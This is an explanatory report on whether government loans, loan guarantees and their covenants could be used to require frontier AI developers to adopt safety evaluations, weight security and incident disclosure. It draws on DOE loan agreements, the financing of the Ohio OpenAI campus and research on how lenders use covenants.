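# Using public credit and loan conditions to require safety practices from AI developers

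## What are public credit and loan conditions?

Public credit is lending in which a government either makes the loan itself or provides a loan guarantee, a promise to repay the lender if the borrower does not. In the United States it supports home buyers, students, farms, small businesses, power plants and exporters. At the end of fiscal year 2024 the federal government had $1.8 trillion of direct loans outstanding and had guaranteed another $2.2 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*.

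Loans come with conditions that the borrower promises to meet, such as keeping its plant insured, sending in accounts every quarter and not selling the business without asking. If the borrower breaks these promises, the lender can stop paying out the loan or demand its money back. When governments lend, they often add terms that have little to do with repayment, such as a minimum wage for construction workers. Making public support depend on the recipient's conduct is called conditionality. In principle, it could extend to the safety practices of frontier AI developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time.

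Three safety practices are the main candidates for these conditions. Evaluations are structured tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, behavior or safeguards. A tester might check whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, or how easily a user can get it to comply after it has refused a request. Model security mostly means protecting the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Incident disclosure means telling a government body or the public when something has gone wrong, such as when someone has stolen weights or a model has acted outside the limits its developer set.

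A legislature could require safety practices by law, but an agency can negotiate loan conditions firm by firm and in more detail than a statute usually allows, because the borrower agrees to them. A lender also sees documents that outsiders do not, and if it pays in installments, it can check compliance at each payment. However, the conditions bind only firms that want the money, and only while they owe it. They also work only if borrowers behave differently because of what they sign, which is an empirical question.

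A government that lends money has a claim to repayment and to whatever else the borrower promises in the loan agreement. Other kinds of public support give it different rights. A grant doesn't have to be repaid, so a government that wants the money back after a broken promise needs a separate right to recover it. An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, with a share of the gains and usually a vote, but the firm has no date by which it must pay the money back. Under a procurement contract, the government buys a product or service, and the terms mostly concern that purchase.

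### From application to final draw

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) guarantees loans for energy projects under Title XVII of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and public documents show how one of these loans works. Constellation Energy Generation's *Loan Guarantee Agreement* (2025) covers a loan of up to $1 billion for restarting a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, whose power is meant partly for data centers. The lender is the Federal Financing Bank, which the U.S. government owns, so this is economically a government loan even though its legal form is a guarantee. DOE both guarantees the loan and services it, meaning that it approves payments and monitors the borrower.

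A commercial bank can replace the Federal Financing Bank as the program's lender. DOE may then guarantee at most 90 percent of the loan, so the bank bears some of the risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Loan Guarantees for Clean Energy Projects* (2023) also requires the bank to take as much care as it would with an unguaranteed loan. Both rules address the worry that a fully protected lender has little reason to check the borrower.

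The application has two parts. DOE first checks whether the type of project is eligible, then whether the project is ready to build and likely to repay the loan. Research, development and demonstration projects do not qualify. Projects that pass both parts go into due diligence, in which DOE's staff and outside advisers examine the designs, contracts, costs and revenue forecasts. The applicant pays the advisers' fees, typically $3 million to $6 million by closing, and owes them even if the loan never closes, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Program Guidance for the Title 17 Energy Financing Program* (2026). The process commonly takes up to a year to reach a commitment. DOE can refuse at any point before then, and the applicant cannot appeal, though it can withdraw and borrow elsewhere.

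If the two sides agree on a term sheet, the applicant's acceptance turns it into a conditional commitment. This is an offer of a guarantee, subject to conditions precedent, which the borrower must meet before the loan closes or before each payment of loan money. Examples in the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Getting to Know LPO* (2023) include raising a set amount of the owners' own money, finishing environmental permitting and meeting engineering standards. Most commitments become loans, but some applicants never meet the conditions and get nothing. For Constellation, DOE made the commitment and closed the loan together, a first for the program office according to DOE's *EDF Project* page.

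The parties sign the agreement at closing. Constellation had to provide, among many other things, audited accounts, proof of insurance, a schedule of the permits it needed and an investment-grade credit rating (a rating agency's judgment that default is fairly unlikely). After closing, DOE is obliged to approve payments when the borrower has met the conditions for them, though it keeps wide discretion in judging whether the borrower has met them.

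Constellation then receives the loan in installments called draws. It may request a draw once a quarter, at least 20 business days ahead. The loan reimburses costs Constellation has already incurred, so it must submit invoices or similar proof. Total draws may never exceed 80 percent of the eligible costs to date. DOE rechecks a list of conditions for each draw. The statements Constellation made at signing must still be true, its credit rating must still be investment grade, and its contractors must have paid the required wages. DOE then tells the Federal Financing Bank to pay. If either DOE or the bank finds before the payment date that a condition has not been met, it can issue a "drawstop" notice to stop the payment. If the money is paid anyway, Constellation must return it within five business days.

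A lender can enforce conditions most easily when the borrower draws on the loan, because withholding the next payment requires no lawsuit and does not push the borrower into default. The lender loses this option when the draw period ends. Constellation's ends by September 15, 2030, whereas program loans can run for up to 30 years. A safety condition that matters mainly after construction, such as testing each new AI model, would need another means of enforcement for most of the loan's life.

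### Reporting and covenants

The borrower must report to the lender while the debt is outstanding. Constellation must send DOE a progress report every month until the reactor restarts, financial statements every quarter, and regular environmental reports. With each set of financial statements, a finance officer must certify that the company is not in default or explain what has gone wrong. The company must also tell DOE about certain bad news, including a default or a credit downgrade, within five business days of learning of it.

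DOE's right to inspect the borrower directly is weaker. The regulation calls for access to the borrower's offices and the project site at all reasonable times. Constellation's contract lets DOE audit the data the company submits, but the general right to visit, inspect the books and question staff applies only after an event of default or a sufficiently bad credit downgrade. Even then, the company may withhold non-financial trade secrets if it tells DOE it is doing so. Constellation has strong credit and seems to have negotiated less intrusion than the regulation describes. The trade-secret exception would matter a great deal with an AI developer, since much of what an evaluator would want to see is a trade secret.

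The promises are called covenants, and they come in two broad types. Financial covenants set limits on numbers in the borrower's accounts. One might require the firm to hold a minimum amount of cash. Another might cap its debt as a share of its total capital (debt plus the owners' equity). AEP Transmission Company's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists this ratio among the terms of a DOE-guaranteed loan of up to $1.6 billion for power lines. Suppose a firm has $60 million of debt and $40 million of equity, and a covenant caps the ratio at 65 percent. The firm's ratio is 60 percent, so it can borrow about $14 million more before it is in breach. The lender can calculate the ratio from audited accounts, and there is little room for argument once the contract has defined the terms.

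Conduct covenants concern what the firm does. Constellation must comply with environmental law and carry the insurance that is normal in the nuclear industry. It may not pledge its assets to other creditors, apart from listed exceptions, unless DOE's loan gets equal security, and it may merge with another company only if the surviving firm is investment grade and takes on the debt. These terms protect repayment, at least indirectly. Other terms do nothing for repayment and, if anything, raise the borrower's costs. At least half the tonnage of loan-funded equipment shipped by sea must go on US-flagged ships, where such ships are available at fair rates, and construction workers must receive prevailing local wages. These terms are in the contract because Congress put them in statutes that apply to the program, so public lending already includes conditions that serve other policies.

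The wage rule also shows how loan conditions can apply to firms that never signed the loan agreement. Constellation must write the wage terms into its construction contracts and make sure that contractors and subcontractors follow them. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause, and it can also bind a borrower's tenants or customers.

The cybersecurity covenant is the conduct covenant in the agreement that comes closest to an AI safety term. Constellation must comply, in all material respects, with the cybersecurity requirements that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, apply to the plant. DOE did not have to write a security standard, and it can look to those bodies for signs of noncompliance. A lender in a field without such requirements has to find or write them and then judge compliance itself.

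### Default, waiver and payoff

An event of default is a breach that lets the lender stop payments or demand immediate repayment. A broken covenant does not always become an event of default at once. Constellation's contract first gives the company time to repair the breach, and the amount of time depends on the type of breach.

| Breach | Time to repair it before it becomes an event of default |
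|---|---|
| Missed principal or interest | None |
| Misuse of loan money, breach of the shipping rule, a forbidden merger | None |
| Breach of the financial test | The period in the company's bank credit line, or 30 days if it has none |
| Breach of the cybersecurity, insurance or environmental covenants | 30 days, or up to 90 if the company is working on it and has suffered no serious harm from the breach |
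| Breach of the wage rules | No default while the company carries out a repair plan that satisfies DOE |

So a shipment on the wrong vessel can put the company in default faster than a cybersecurity failure. If the company's commercial banks waive a breach of the financial test in time under their own credit line, it does not count as a breach of the company's agreement with DOE either.

After an event of default, DOE may cancel the undrawn part of the loan, demand immediate repayment of everything it is owed, or go to court to make the company perform its obligations. DOE can choose whether to use any of these remedies, except that in bankruptcy the debt falls due automatically. It can also waive a breach (decide not to act on it) at its complete discretion, as long as it does so in writing. The contract contains no schedule of modest fines for minor breaches, and demanding $1 billion overnight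 could wreck the project that the loan was meant to build.

If a borrower in the program misses a payment and does not pay within any grace period, the lender can demand payment from DOE under the guarantee. DOE must pay within 60 days of a valid demand. It then takes over the lender's rights, so the borrower owes DOE, and DOE can seize and sell any collateral, acting through the Attorney General if that requires a court case. The regulation also requires each agreement to secure the intellectual property and software that someone else would need to finish or run the project.

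Constellation can repay its loan early at any time, on ten business days' notice, at a price that the Federal Financing Bank calculates. If it repays everything before the draw period ends, it also gives up the money it has not yet drawn. Prepayment normally ends the covenants along with the debt, so a company that comes to dislike its conditions can escape them by refinancing, if private lenders are willing to lend to it.

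### What a guarantee costs the government

Until fiscal year 1992, the US budget recorded only each year's cash flows from a loan or guarantee, as the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Treatment of Federal Credit (Direct Loans and Loan Guarantees)* explains. A new $1 billion loan therefore looked as expensive as a $1 billion grant, while a $1 billion guarantee looked free until the borrower defaulted. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 required the budget to record the credit subsidy instead, which is the present value of the loan or guarantee's expected lifetime cost to the government, net of fees and excluding administrative costs.

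Suppose the government guarantees a $1 billion loan that has a 10 percent chance of default. If the borrower defaults, the government pays the lender the full amount and later recovers 60 percent of it.

Expected loss = $1 billion × 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = $40 million

Discounting lowers the figure, because a future loss costs less in today's money. If the default and the recovery both came in year five, and the government's borrowing rate were 4 percent, the $40 million would have a present value of about $33 million. An upfront risk charge of 1 percent, or $10 million, would reduce the credit subsidy to about $23 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of default. If that chance were 20 percent, the subsidy would be about $56 million.

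In DOE's program, either Congress appropriates money for the credit subsidy or the borrower pays it, and the White House Office of Management and Budget must approve the estimate of the subsidy. A modest appropriation can therefore support a very large loan, which is much of the reason credit appeals to a government short of cash.

The official figure probably understates what the public gives away. The government calculates it by discounting future payments at the Treasury's borrowing rates, while private investors demand extra return for the risk that many borrowers will default at once in a bad economy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* estimates that the year's new loans and guarantees will save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under the 1990 act's rules, but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value, which includes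 that market risk.

The same accounting applies to later changes to a loan. If DOE agrees to a waiver or amendment that counts as a modification under the act and raises the credit subsidy, Congress or the borrower must cover the increase before the change takes effect. Excusing a missed financial test could well trigger that rule, but excusing a missed safety test might not if the lapse did not change the odds of repayment.

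## Which AI projects get public credit, and who signs the loan?

As of December 2026, US public credit for AI goes mainly to the electricity supply, and the borrowers are mostly utilities and power companies. Frontier AI developers often rent their data centers or buy computing from a cloud company, so another firm owns the buildings and borrows to build them. When lenders doubt that a developer can pay its rent for decades, a larger technology company may guarantee the deal. A safety condition in a typical federal loan would therefore bind a firm that doesn't train AI models.

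### The order to finance data centers

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He told the Commerce Secretary to start an initiative to provide financial support for large data centers, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). He also revoked an earlier order that had attached safety terms to AI data centers on federal land.

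Almost any large AI data center could qualify, since the main requirement is that it add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI work. Projects that supply data centers with turbines, power lines or chips can qualify too. None of the criteria concern how an AI developer behaves. The order treats the lead provider of financial and other support as the project's sponsor, which may not be the firm that will use the computers.

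The order provided no money or lending power. Trump set no deadline for the initiative and made it subject to existing law and appropriations. He told other agencies to list the support they could already offer, which suggested relying on existing programs like DOE's. There is little public evidence that Commerce created a loan program for data centers, although it has helped arrange individual projects, including a very large one in Ohio.

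The permitting side of the order is easier to trace. In June 2026 the Ohio project became the first computing project to enter FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permit reviews and publishes their schedules, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

One clause in the order could mildly discourage agencies from attaching detailed conditions. Federal financing is exempt from review under the main environmental statute if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. Trump told agencies to presume they lack such control when they provide less than half of a project's cost. Writing a long list of conduct terms into a loan might weaken that presumption.

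### Loans for the power supply

The federal loans that serve data centers come from DOE, through the same program that financed Constellation's reactor. Congress expanded the program in 2025, and DOE can now guarantee up to $250 billion of loans under the program's largest part through September 2028. DOE's *Energy Dominance Financing Amendments* (2025) lists as eligible those projects that reopen or replace a closed energy facility, raise the output of a working one, or supply power that the grid needs to stay reliable. A power plant built to serve a data center could qualify, but the data center itself probably could not.

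DOE's largest loans of this kind, totaling $26.5 billion, are to subsidiaries of Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States. In July 2026, DOE also completed a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 power-line projects in Texas, intended to meet demand from data centers (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*).

DOE has also offered up to $17.5 billion in loans toward ten large nuclear reactors. Seven utilities and energy companies had signed letters of intent by June 2026, and DOE planned to choose five of them to host two reactors each, according to ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026). Each project could borrow up to $3.5 billion to order parts that take years to make, but the loans do not cover construction. The utilities and Westinghouse, which designed the reactor, would add up to $5 billion of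 their own money across the five projects.

These three sets of loans total about $47 billion if DOE lends the full amount for the reactors. The reactors will not produce power until the mid-2030s, and nobody knows which AI firms will use it. A loan condition about AI models would be hard to write because the borrower does not yet know who its customers will be.

Even when the customers are known, they don't sign anything with DOE. A utility that applies for a loan must promise to pass on the financial benefit to its customers or the communities it serves, so data centers and households alike may get cheaper power. A flow-down clause could in principle require the utility to put safety terms in its contract with the data center, which would have to put them in its contract with the AI developer. But utilities often have a legal duty to serve customers at regulated rates, and may not be free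 to cut off a customer for skipping an evaluation.

Congress can also remove loan conditions, as it did in 2025. Until then, fossil-fuel power projects in this part of the program had to control their emissions, and applicants had to analyze how their projects would affect nearby communities. Congress dropped both requirements. If a safety condition depended on the same statute, Congress could remove it from future loans too.

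### The Ohio campus

The clearest example of a borrower and an AI developer being different companies is PORTS-Pike, a data center campus planned for OpenAI in southern Ohio. Converge Digest reported that the Commerce and Energy Departments announced a partnership with the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio to develop the campus. The site combines private land with land the Energy Department controls at a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI (2026) has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028.

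SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, will supply the computing equipment and back part of the financing (Nvidia, 2026). The government's role extends beyond the land. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the United States owns the electricity from the planned gas plant and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get it.

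| Party | What it does at the Ohio campus | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Controls part of the land, owns the power from the gas plant | OpenAI; Smith |
| Japan | Funds the gas plant under a 2025 trade agreement | Smith |
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and runs the data centers; runs the gas plant for a fee | Nvidia; Smith |
| AEP Ohio | Builds new power lines, which SB Energy pays for | Data Center Frontier; OpenAI |
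| OpenAI | Leases the data centers for 20 years | OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Supplies the computing equipment and guarantees part of the buildings' value | Data Center Frontier |

SB Energy has to finance each phase of the data centers. OpenAI starts paying rent only when capacity is completed, and it has said that development still depends on permits and financing. SB Energy's lenders will care a great deal about whether OpenAI pays, because the rent repays their loans. But OpenAI's promises are in the lease, so a lender that wanted OpenAI to test or secure its models would need to get those terms into the lease or sign a separate agreement with OpenAI.

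The separation isn't complete, because OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy. That stake might give OpenAI some influence over the borrower and some interest in preventing a default, but it does not normally make OpenAI responsible for the borrower's covenants. A shareholder is a separate legal person from the company, so a lender that wants promises from the shareholder has to ask for them.

The government may have had more bargaining power when it allocated the electricity than it would have had as a lender. Smith reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks for the site in July 2026, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each approached Lutnick about it. Several frontier developers therefore wanted something scarce that a Cabinet secretary could help grant or refuse. OpenAI's published commitments for the campus, on which it will report every year, cover local hiring, community grants,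 water and energy, but not testing or securing its AI models.

The US and Japanese governments share the proceeds from the gas plant's power sales until Japan has recovered its investment, after which the American share rises to 90 percent. The US government would therefore earn money from selling electricity to the campus. That gives it a financial reason to keep the tenant, which could make it less willing to enforce terms that might interrupt the tenant's work.

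### Guarantees from technology companies

SB Energy needed outside support because OpenAI is a risky tenant to lend against. As of July 2026, it had never made a profit and had no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia first discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion, covering both the construction debt and the lease. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during trading on the day the news came out. Investors worried that Nvidia was paying for demand for its own chips.

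In August, Nvidia settled on a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion for roughly the first half of the campus. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said that lenders normally spread this sort of risk among several partners and that Nvidia had been taking on too much of it alone (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

The guarantee mainly protects the value of the buildings. According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), if OpenAI stops paying rent or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, SB Energy must first look for a new tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. Nvidia pays the remaining shortfall. If the guaranteed value of one building is $10 billion and SB Energy recovers $7 billion from a replacement lease, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything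 it pays, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Accounts differ somewhat on what Nvidia's guarantee covers. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that it covers lease and power payments, while Fortune reports that it supports some of those payments and the buildings' value. In all of these accounts, Nvidia is exposed if OpenAI fails to pay, and SB Energy can use Nvidia's stronger credit to borrow.

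Nvidia's guarantee also has conditions precedent. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, explaining that the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centers become ready for service. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Its exposure then falls as OpenAI pays rent.

Kress, by then also interim chief executive, clarified the terms in November 2026. The Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, so Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls earlier, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She said she was explaining existing terms and that Nvidia was carefully considering which companies to help. Lenders may have to accept some risk themselves during the early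 stages.

Nvidia's guarantees for all its partners had a combined maximum of $118 billion by then (International Business Times, *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion*, 2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026), but that is weak evidence of the eventual cost because the Ohio guarantee had not yet taken effect.

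In return for the guarantee, the part of the campus that Nvidia backs must use only Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes the company's aim as securing land, power and buildings "exclusively for NVIDIA AI factories". Kress estimated that each generation of equipment at the campus could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and the site could go through several generations over 20 years. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has an option to back the rest of the campus.

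The equipment rule is a useful precedent for safety conditions because a guarantor has obtained a term about what happens inside a frontier developer's data center. The term does little to protect repayment, and it might even make the buildings harder to rent to a company that prefers another supplier. But Nvidia can easily tell whose chips are in the building, and it loses sales if it fails to enforce the rule. A government lender would need expert evaluators to check a safety term and might gain nothing financially from enforcing it.

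Nvidia also warned investors in its August 2026 quarterly filing that guarantees expose it to problems it may be unable to control, including customers that cannot raise money, late projects, power shortages and local opposition. A public guarantor would face the same risks. It would also have to decide whether to enforce a safety condition on a project already short of money or behind schedule.

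Google, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, has supported it in a similar way. In December 2025 the data center company Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $7 billion lease in Louisiana with Fluidstack, a cloud company working with Anthropic. Google guarantees the lease payments. Anthropic can use the site's computing without borrowing to build it or signing the main lease. Such deals also weaken the government's bargaining position, because developers that can get private guarantees need public ones less.

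### Public lending in other countries

China's state-owned banks can lend directly to AI firms. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, of financial support over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. The promise covers far more than data centers and electricity. Because the state owns the bank, it can influence who gets the money without a separate guarantee program.

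The European Commission announced plans in February 2025 for a €20 billion fund to support "AI gigafactories", very large computing centers for training models. Consortia of companies and public bodies would build them, and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, could provide loans. An AI developer might belong to a consortium without being the borrower. Whether a loan condition applied to that developer would then depend on the agreement among the consortium's members.

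In South Korea, public credit reaches AI companies more directly. The National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, plans to provide 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) to strategic industries over five years, with about a fifth for AI. The government guarantees the bonds that raise half of the money, and the fund can make cheap loans or buy shares. The government could therefore set terms when the fund lends to or invests in an AI company, even though the government guarantees only the fund's debt.

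The Ohio campus already involves Japanese public finance, because the gas plant is part of a $550 billion package of investments that Japan promised in exchange for lower US tariffs. Japan planned to provide the money largely through two public bodies, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and the export insurer NEXI, as loans, guarantees and some equity. One government can therefore help pay for an AI project while another helps choose who uses it. If the two wanted different safety terms, they would have to settle the difference in their agreement.

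### Bailouts and government stakes

The idea of federal guarantees for AI developers quickly became politically toxic. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help pay for the company's data centers. She said federal loan guarantees would make borrowing much cheaper and let OpenAI and its investors borrow more. OpenAI had committed to more than $1 trillion of infrastructure deals that year, while its revenue was in the tens of billions, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

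Friar withdrew the suggestion within days and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Chief executive Sam Altman added that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI and argued that other companies would replace any developer that failed. He did want to make permits and power generation easier to get.

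OpenAI had nevertheless asked for public credit in an October 2025 letter to the White House science office. It proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees to help manufacturers expand, along with a wider tax credit that would also cover AI data centers. Altman later confirmed that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US chip factories. These requests are consistent with the denial if one considers only who borrows, since the loans would go to manufacturers. But cheaper chips and electrical equipment would also lower OpenAI's costs, so it could benefit from public credit without accepting any loan conditions itself.

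The argument has continued in Congress, where a House resolution opposes bailouts of AI companies. Such a resolution expresses the chamber's opinion and cannot by itself stop an agency from lending. People also disagree about whether BAAJA, a permitting bill, amounts to a hidden bailout. Faster permits can be worth a lot of money to a developer, so in that sense they are public support. But a permit creates no debt, so it gives the government no covenants to enforce and no loan payments to withhold.

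There has also been talk of the government taking shares in AI companies. It has already taken stakes elsewhere in the supply chain. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants Intel had already been awarded. Later that year, DOE obtained rights to 5 percent of the mining company Lithium Americas and 5 percent of its main project when it renegotiated its loan to the company.

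Owning shares does not necessarily give the government much control. In the Intel deal, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake in an AI developer on the same terms would let taxpayers share in the profits, but officials would need a separate agreement to require evaluations or inspect the company's security.

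## Do loan covenants change what borrowers do?

Most research on covenants concerns private bank loans, where breaching a financial covenant clearly changes how borrowers invest. There is less evidence on whether covenants affect pollution and other conduct, and the results are more mixed.

### Why contracts hand control to lenders

No contract can cover everything that might happen over the life of a long loan. In *Financial Contracting*, Hart (2001) gives the example of a computer maker and a software company that signed an agreement in 1980 and could hardly have planned for the rise of the internet. But the two sides can agree in advance who will decide when something unexpected happens.

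Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, worked out who should control a project, and Hart illustrates their argument with numbers. Suppose an entrepreneur is entitled to 10 percent of a project's cash, an investor gets the rest, and the entrepreneur also gets personal satisfaction worth $100 from keeping the project going. If closing it now would save $200, the two would be better off overall if it closed. But the entrepreneur's share of the saving is only $20, so an entrepreneur in charge would keep it open. An investor in charge would close it and gain $180. If closing saved only $80, the investor would still close it to gain $72, even though the entrepreneur would lose satisfaction worth $100.

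The investor should therefore have control in some circumstances and the entrepreneur in others. Because the entrepreneur's satisfaction can't be measured, the contract assigns control based on a signal that both sides can check, such as low earnings. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, since the borrower stays in charge until it breaks a covenant. The lender can then waive its right to immediate repayment in exchange for influence over the borrower.

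The signal that triggers a contract term can be nonfinancial. Hart describes a study of 213 venture capital investments in which investors took full control of companies that did poorly. Some of the contracts also gave founders a larger share of the cash if the Food and Drug Administration approved their product. Investors could use the agency's decision instead of judging the drug themselves.

This theory leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose that continuing a project would earn $50 for the investor and the entrepreneur but expose the neighbors to $500 of expected harm. Both would want to continue, so it wouldn't matter which of them had control. A safety covenant has the same problem if the lender bears none of the harm that the covenant is meant to prevent.

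### What happens when lenders stop bearing losses

Monitoring costs money, so a lender will normally pay for it only if it expects to lose less as a result. Suppose a bank lends $100 million and would lose $60 million in a default. It can cut the chance of default from 10 percent to 7 percent by spending $1 million on monitoring.

Expected saving = $60 million × 0.03 = $1.8 million

Without a guarantee, monitoring is worth the cost to the bank. If the government guarantees 90 percent of the loan and shares losses in proportion, the bank's expected saving falls to $180,000 and it would rather not monitor. With a full guarantee, it saves nothing. The government then gets most or all of the benefit of monitoring, so it must monitor the loan itself or require the bank to. In this example, DOE's rule that a commercial bank must keep at least 10 percent of the risk would not be enough to make the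 bank monitor, which is why DOE's separate rule about the bank's standard of care matters.

The closest evidence on borrowers' conduct comes from a change in pollution law. In 1990, a federal appeals court ruled that lenders could have to pay to clean up a borrower's site if they held it as collateral and could influence how the borrower handled its waste. In 1996, Congress limited this liability to lenders involved in day-to-day decisions. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) compared industrial sites in the court's region with sites elsewhere, before and after the change.

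After lenders became less exposed to cleanup costs, sites in the region increased their on-site pollution by 13.7 percent relative to sites elsewhere. They became 17.5 percent more likely to commit at least one environmental violation, and cut their efforts to reduce pollution at the source by about 37 percent. Production did not measurably change. Smokestack emissions, which the cleanup law did not cover, did not measurably change either, so a general decline in environmental standards is a less likely explanation.

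The effects were larger at companies that were heavily indebted or close to bankruptcy. This fits the idea that lenders had been pressing borrowers to limit pollution, but Bellon lacked good data on the firms' bank loans and had to infer the lenders' role. A guarantee also differs from the 1996 law because it protects the lender against default without changing the lender's liability for pollution. Still, Bellon's results suggest that lenders can influence conduct unrelated to production, and that they exert less influence when they have less to lose.

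### What lenders do after a financial breach

The effect of a breach is hard to measure because companies that break financial covenants are often already in trouble and might have cut spending anyway. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) addresses this by comparing companies just above and just below a covenant threshold. If a covenant requires a net worth above $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion differs little from one with $0.95 billion, except that the lender can demand its money back from the second.

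One study examined US loans from 1994 to 2005 that required either a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. After a breach, companies cut their quarterly investment by about 1 percent of their capital, a 13 percent drop from its previous level. The result was nearly the same among only the companies close to the threshold. Of the companies with a net worth covenant, 31 percent breached it, and 37 percent of those with a ratio covenant did.

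The size of the cut depended heavily on the borrower and its relationship with the lender.

| Borrower | Fall in quarterly investment after a breach, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| New to its lender | 1.7% |
| Long-time customer of its lender | 0.2% |
| Borrowing from one lender | 2.3% |
| Borrowing from a large group of lenders | 0.3% |
| Holding a lot of cash | 2.1% |
| Holding little cash | 0.2% |

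A government agency's first loan to an AI company would resemble the cases where covenants had large effects, since the agency would be a new lender and probably the only one on that loan. But Chava and Roberts warn against assuming that the investment cuts were good for the companies. Lenders may stop wasteful projects, or they may stop good ones because lenders gain little if a risky project succeeds.

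When a borrower breaks a loan covenant, lenders can demand immediate repayment but rarely do. They almost always waive the breach and ask for something in return, according to *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009). When Digital Generation Systems broke a debt covenant in 2005, its lenders granted a waiver but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million. They also raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on equipment and buildings. The company had very strong cash flow the next year.

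When a company breaches a loan covenant, its lenders can influence even who runs it. Nini and colleagues studied the filings of US public companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that the chance of a company forcing out its chief executive rose from about 1.5 percent before a breach to roughly 4 percent in the quarter after it. Companies that had been growing their assets by 10 percent a year shrank them by 6 percent in the year after a breach. Cash flow and share prices then improved on average, which suggests that the lenders' advice was often good.

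The lender's expertise also seems to matter. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, which uses Census data on individual workplaces, finds that companies that breach a covenant cut jobs and investment mainly at their less productive sites and in non-core businesses. These cuts were concentrated among borrowers whose main lenders had experience in the industry. A lender that doesn't understand frontier AI may have the same legal rights after a breach but know much less about what to ask for.

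Studies of breaches also miss some of the effect of covenants, because companies try to avoid breaches. Adler finds that companies approaching a covenant threshold borrow less and instead issue shares or draw on their cash. A covenant that no one breaches may therefore be working well, or it may be too loose to matter.

### How often lenders change the terms

Companies and their lenders usually renegotiate loans before they are due. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The amount, interest rate or maturity changed before the due date in 75 percent of the agreements. The share was over 90 percent for loans longer than one year and 96 percent for loans longer than three years.

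On average, the changes moved the loan's maturity by 64 percent of its original length, the amount by 43 percent and the interest margin by 40 percent. Fewer than 18 percent of the changes were directly or indirectly connected to a covenant breach or missed payment. More often, the company's finances or the credit market had changed, and one side could get a better deal.

Roberts and Sufi did not count amendments that changed only a covenant. Luneva (2025) did, using a random sample of loans to US companies, and found that about 29 percent of the contracts had a financial covenant amended at least once. About 70 percent of these amendments came within a year of the loan, and 43 percent came when the borrower had not broken any covenant. Roberts (2011), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, argues that companies accept restrictive contracts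 because they can renegotiate them. By his count, the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or once every nine months.

This flexibility is mostly good for a bank and its borrower, but it is a serious problem when a covenant protects someone else. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) argues that a contract is a weak commitment if the parties can drop a term whenever both would gain. Suppose a safety test costs the borrower $5 million and is worth nothing to the lender. Any waiver fee between zero and $5 million would leave both better off, and the people the test protects would have no say in the waiver. A public lender is supposed to represent those people, although some public programs have also waived their own terms.

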